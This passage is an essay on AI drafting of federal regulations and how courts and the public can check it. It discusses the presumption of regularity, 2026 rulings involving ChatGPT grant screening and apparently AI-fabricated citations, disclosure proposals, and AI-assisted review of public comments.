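Several of these tests are hardest to meet for amendments, because each amendment needs its own comments, reasons and warning. This gives a government that wants to move fast a legal incentive to use a formula or a machine's commands instead of amending its rules. *An Administrative Jurisprudence* criticises a settled American doctrine that makes this easier, under which agencies don't have to justify making policy case by case rather than by general rule.

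### Dooling's information gap

To apply these tests, a court has to know something about how the government reached its decision, so Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State, worries about AI drafting that agencies don't disclose and readers can't detect. In the abstract that Legal Theory Blog posted on 30 September 2026, she argues that the presumption of regularity reinforces this secrecy. Under this presumption, American courts assume that officials did their work properly unless someone produces clear evidence otherwise. A challenger who can't tell whether AI drafted a regulation can't produce that evidence, so a rule that no official really thought about may survive.

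Court procedure makes these rules harder to check. Judges usually review a regulation using a record that the agency compiles, and agencies generally leave internal drafts out of it. A challenger who suspects misconduct may need evidence of it before a court allows a search beyond that record.

Dooling accepts that the public has never known which staff members write a rule, or whether an outside interest supplied the wording. She thinks this was tolerable only while people could assume that agencies controlled their own rules. Contractors had already weakened that assumption. Dooling and Potter warn in *Regulatory Body Shops* that heavy reliance on contractors can lower the quality of an agency's reasoning. Dooling now argues that AI destroys the assumption that agencies control their rules.

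Authorship doesn't seem to matter if the reasons for a rule are good. A minister who reads an AI draft, understands it and agrees with it has still made a decision, so AI drafting alone is a weak ground for striking down a rule. But a court can't see whether the minister read the draft, and has relied on the written explanation as evidence that somebody thought the rule through. A post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, suggests that the procedure may err by treating text as "a proxy for intellectual engagement" now that text is so easy to produce. Dooling also calls having a "human in the loop" an impoverished idea of what agencies owe the public on important rules.

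### What has come out in court

Two rulings in 2026 show that challengers can sometimes get the facts. In the humanities grants case, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency gave ChatGPT descriptions of grants and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Ascher (2026) recounts in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event affected "Black civil rights". The government argued that the chatbot had only provided context. The court held that the answers were the government's own because it had chosen the tool and written the question.

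That answers the worry that officials could blame a machine. But the judgment in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) rests on free speech, equal protection and lack of statutory authority, not on the use of AI as such. The prompts were powerful evidence because the challengers could get them. The judge also had emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony from the officials, which courts seldom allow in an ordinary challenge to a regulation.

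In the teen pregnancy case, the challengers had only the published text. The Department of Health and Human Services wanted grantees to teach "body literacy", an approach to understanding how the body works. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the challengers checked the seven studies cited in support. Two seemed not to exist, and three had been published in different journals from those cited. Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

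Cooper didn't find that AI had written the notices. He didn't need to, because he thought the requirements were probably vague and poorly explained whoever wrote them. This supports the view that existing law can catch bad AI drafting without a special rule. But errors in the footnotes exposed the department. The strongest models now rarely invent sources, so a future notice could have seven real footnotes and still contain reasoning that nobody at the department had considered.

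The dispute also shows that an agency can revise its rules faster than courts can review them, even at a human pace. Another judge had struck down the department's earlier policy for the same programme in October 2025. Eight months later the department issued the new notices, which Cooper faulted for some of the same vagueness, and grantees had to sue again. The injunction did not immediately reinstate cancelled grants.

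Both rulings came before Dooling's abstract appeared. Since then, no court seems to have struck down a regulation on the ground that AI drafted it.

### Disclosure

Since 2022, Congress has required federal agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI, according to a memo from the advocacy group Public Citizen (Skerry, in *Don't Believe the Hype*). An inventory might list a drafting tool without identifying the rules it helped write. In a proposal that has not been adopted, Public Citizen calls for agencies to label documents that AI produced wholly or partly, and to explain which system they used and why.

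Ascher argues that the Administrative Procedure Act may already require some disclosure of AI use, because agencies must reveal the important facts and methods behind a proposed rule. The argument is stronger when a model set an emissions limit than when it edited a paragraph, and Ascher concedes that the duty may not cover every use. Members of the public can also request disclosure, as Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, did when its comment on a proposed federal employment rule asked about the agency's prompts, the outputs and the staff's checks. If a comment makes a legal argument for disclosure, the agency probably has to give a reasoned response, even if it refuses to disclose anything.

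Freedom-of-information requests are slower. The nonprofit Democracy Forward asked several agencies for their prompts, outputs and guidance on using AI in rulemaking. It sued four of them on 1 October 2025, saying they had failed to answer requests from June and July in time, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). If a rule were replaced every 30 days, it could go through two or three versions before a challenger had grounds to sue for the records. Private ownership of the tools is also an obstacle, because governments often buy them without a thorough transparency audit, according to another Notice & Comment post.

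People challenging a rule would learn little from a label such as "AI may have assisted with this document," and nothing if every agency put it on every rule. They would learn more from the prompts, the model version and a record of what officials changed. But agencies may not keep this material, because under the National Archives' guidance, AI use doesn't automatically create a federal record.

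### Can AI speed up the checks?

AI could also help people challenge rules. It can explain a proposal, help a shopkeeper write a comment and search the comments for arguments an agency has missed. If reviewing comments takes weeks because officials read thousands of near-identical letters, AI could save much of that time without reducing anyone's influence on the rule.

Suppose an agency receives 5,000 comments on a proposed rule. At five minutes each, reading them takes about 417 hours. If AI sorts them into 200 distinct arguments and officials spend 15 minutes on each, the work takes 50 hours. Checking a random tenth of the original comments adds about 42 hours, so the total is less than a quarter of the original time. But if only one commenter points out a fatal flaw and the AI misses it, there is a 90 per cent chance that the sample won't include that comment.

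Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, suggests testing such tools on past rulemakings, where officials already know which comments mattered. Ascher also proposes that agencies use AI only as fast as staff can review its work. Under that limit, AI could shorten the time between revisions somewhat, but not to the few minutes a model needs to write a draft.

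Some agencies are using AI to measure the wrong thing in public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether commenters support or oppose a rule, and the Department of Transportation uses it to detect their sentiment, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). But a comment period isn't a vote, so an agency has to answer one engineer's sound objection even if 10,000 people support the rule.

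In an early test, AEI's *AI-Generated Regulations* (2025) had Claude 3.5 respond to comments on a rule about airline refunds. The model ignored some comments and gave too much weight to how many people held a view. Current models are far better, so the test provides little evidence of how well they would do, but agencies should check for the same mistakes. Comment counts are also easy to fake. Skerry reports that Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a proposal to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it.

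Courts could use AI to search records and compare versions of a rule, for example to see whether version 15 repeats the defect in version 3. But if judges make mistakes when using AI, they can lose the time it saves. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an appeals court cancelled an injunction that challengers had won against a Mississippi law on diversity programmes, and gave the case to another judge. The first judge's orders had cited invented quotations and a case that didn't exist, and he had earlier acknowledged that a law clerk used an AI tool to draft one of the orders.

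Faster courts also won't catch up if rulemaking speeds up equally. If AI cuts the time a challenge takes from a year to six months, but agencies revise a rule every 15 days instead of every 30, the rule will still go through twelve versions before judgment. Software can't remove some of those six months, because a person has to notice the harm, decide to fight and find someone to take the case.
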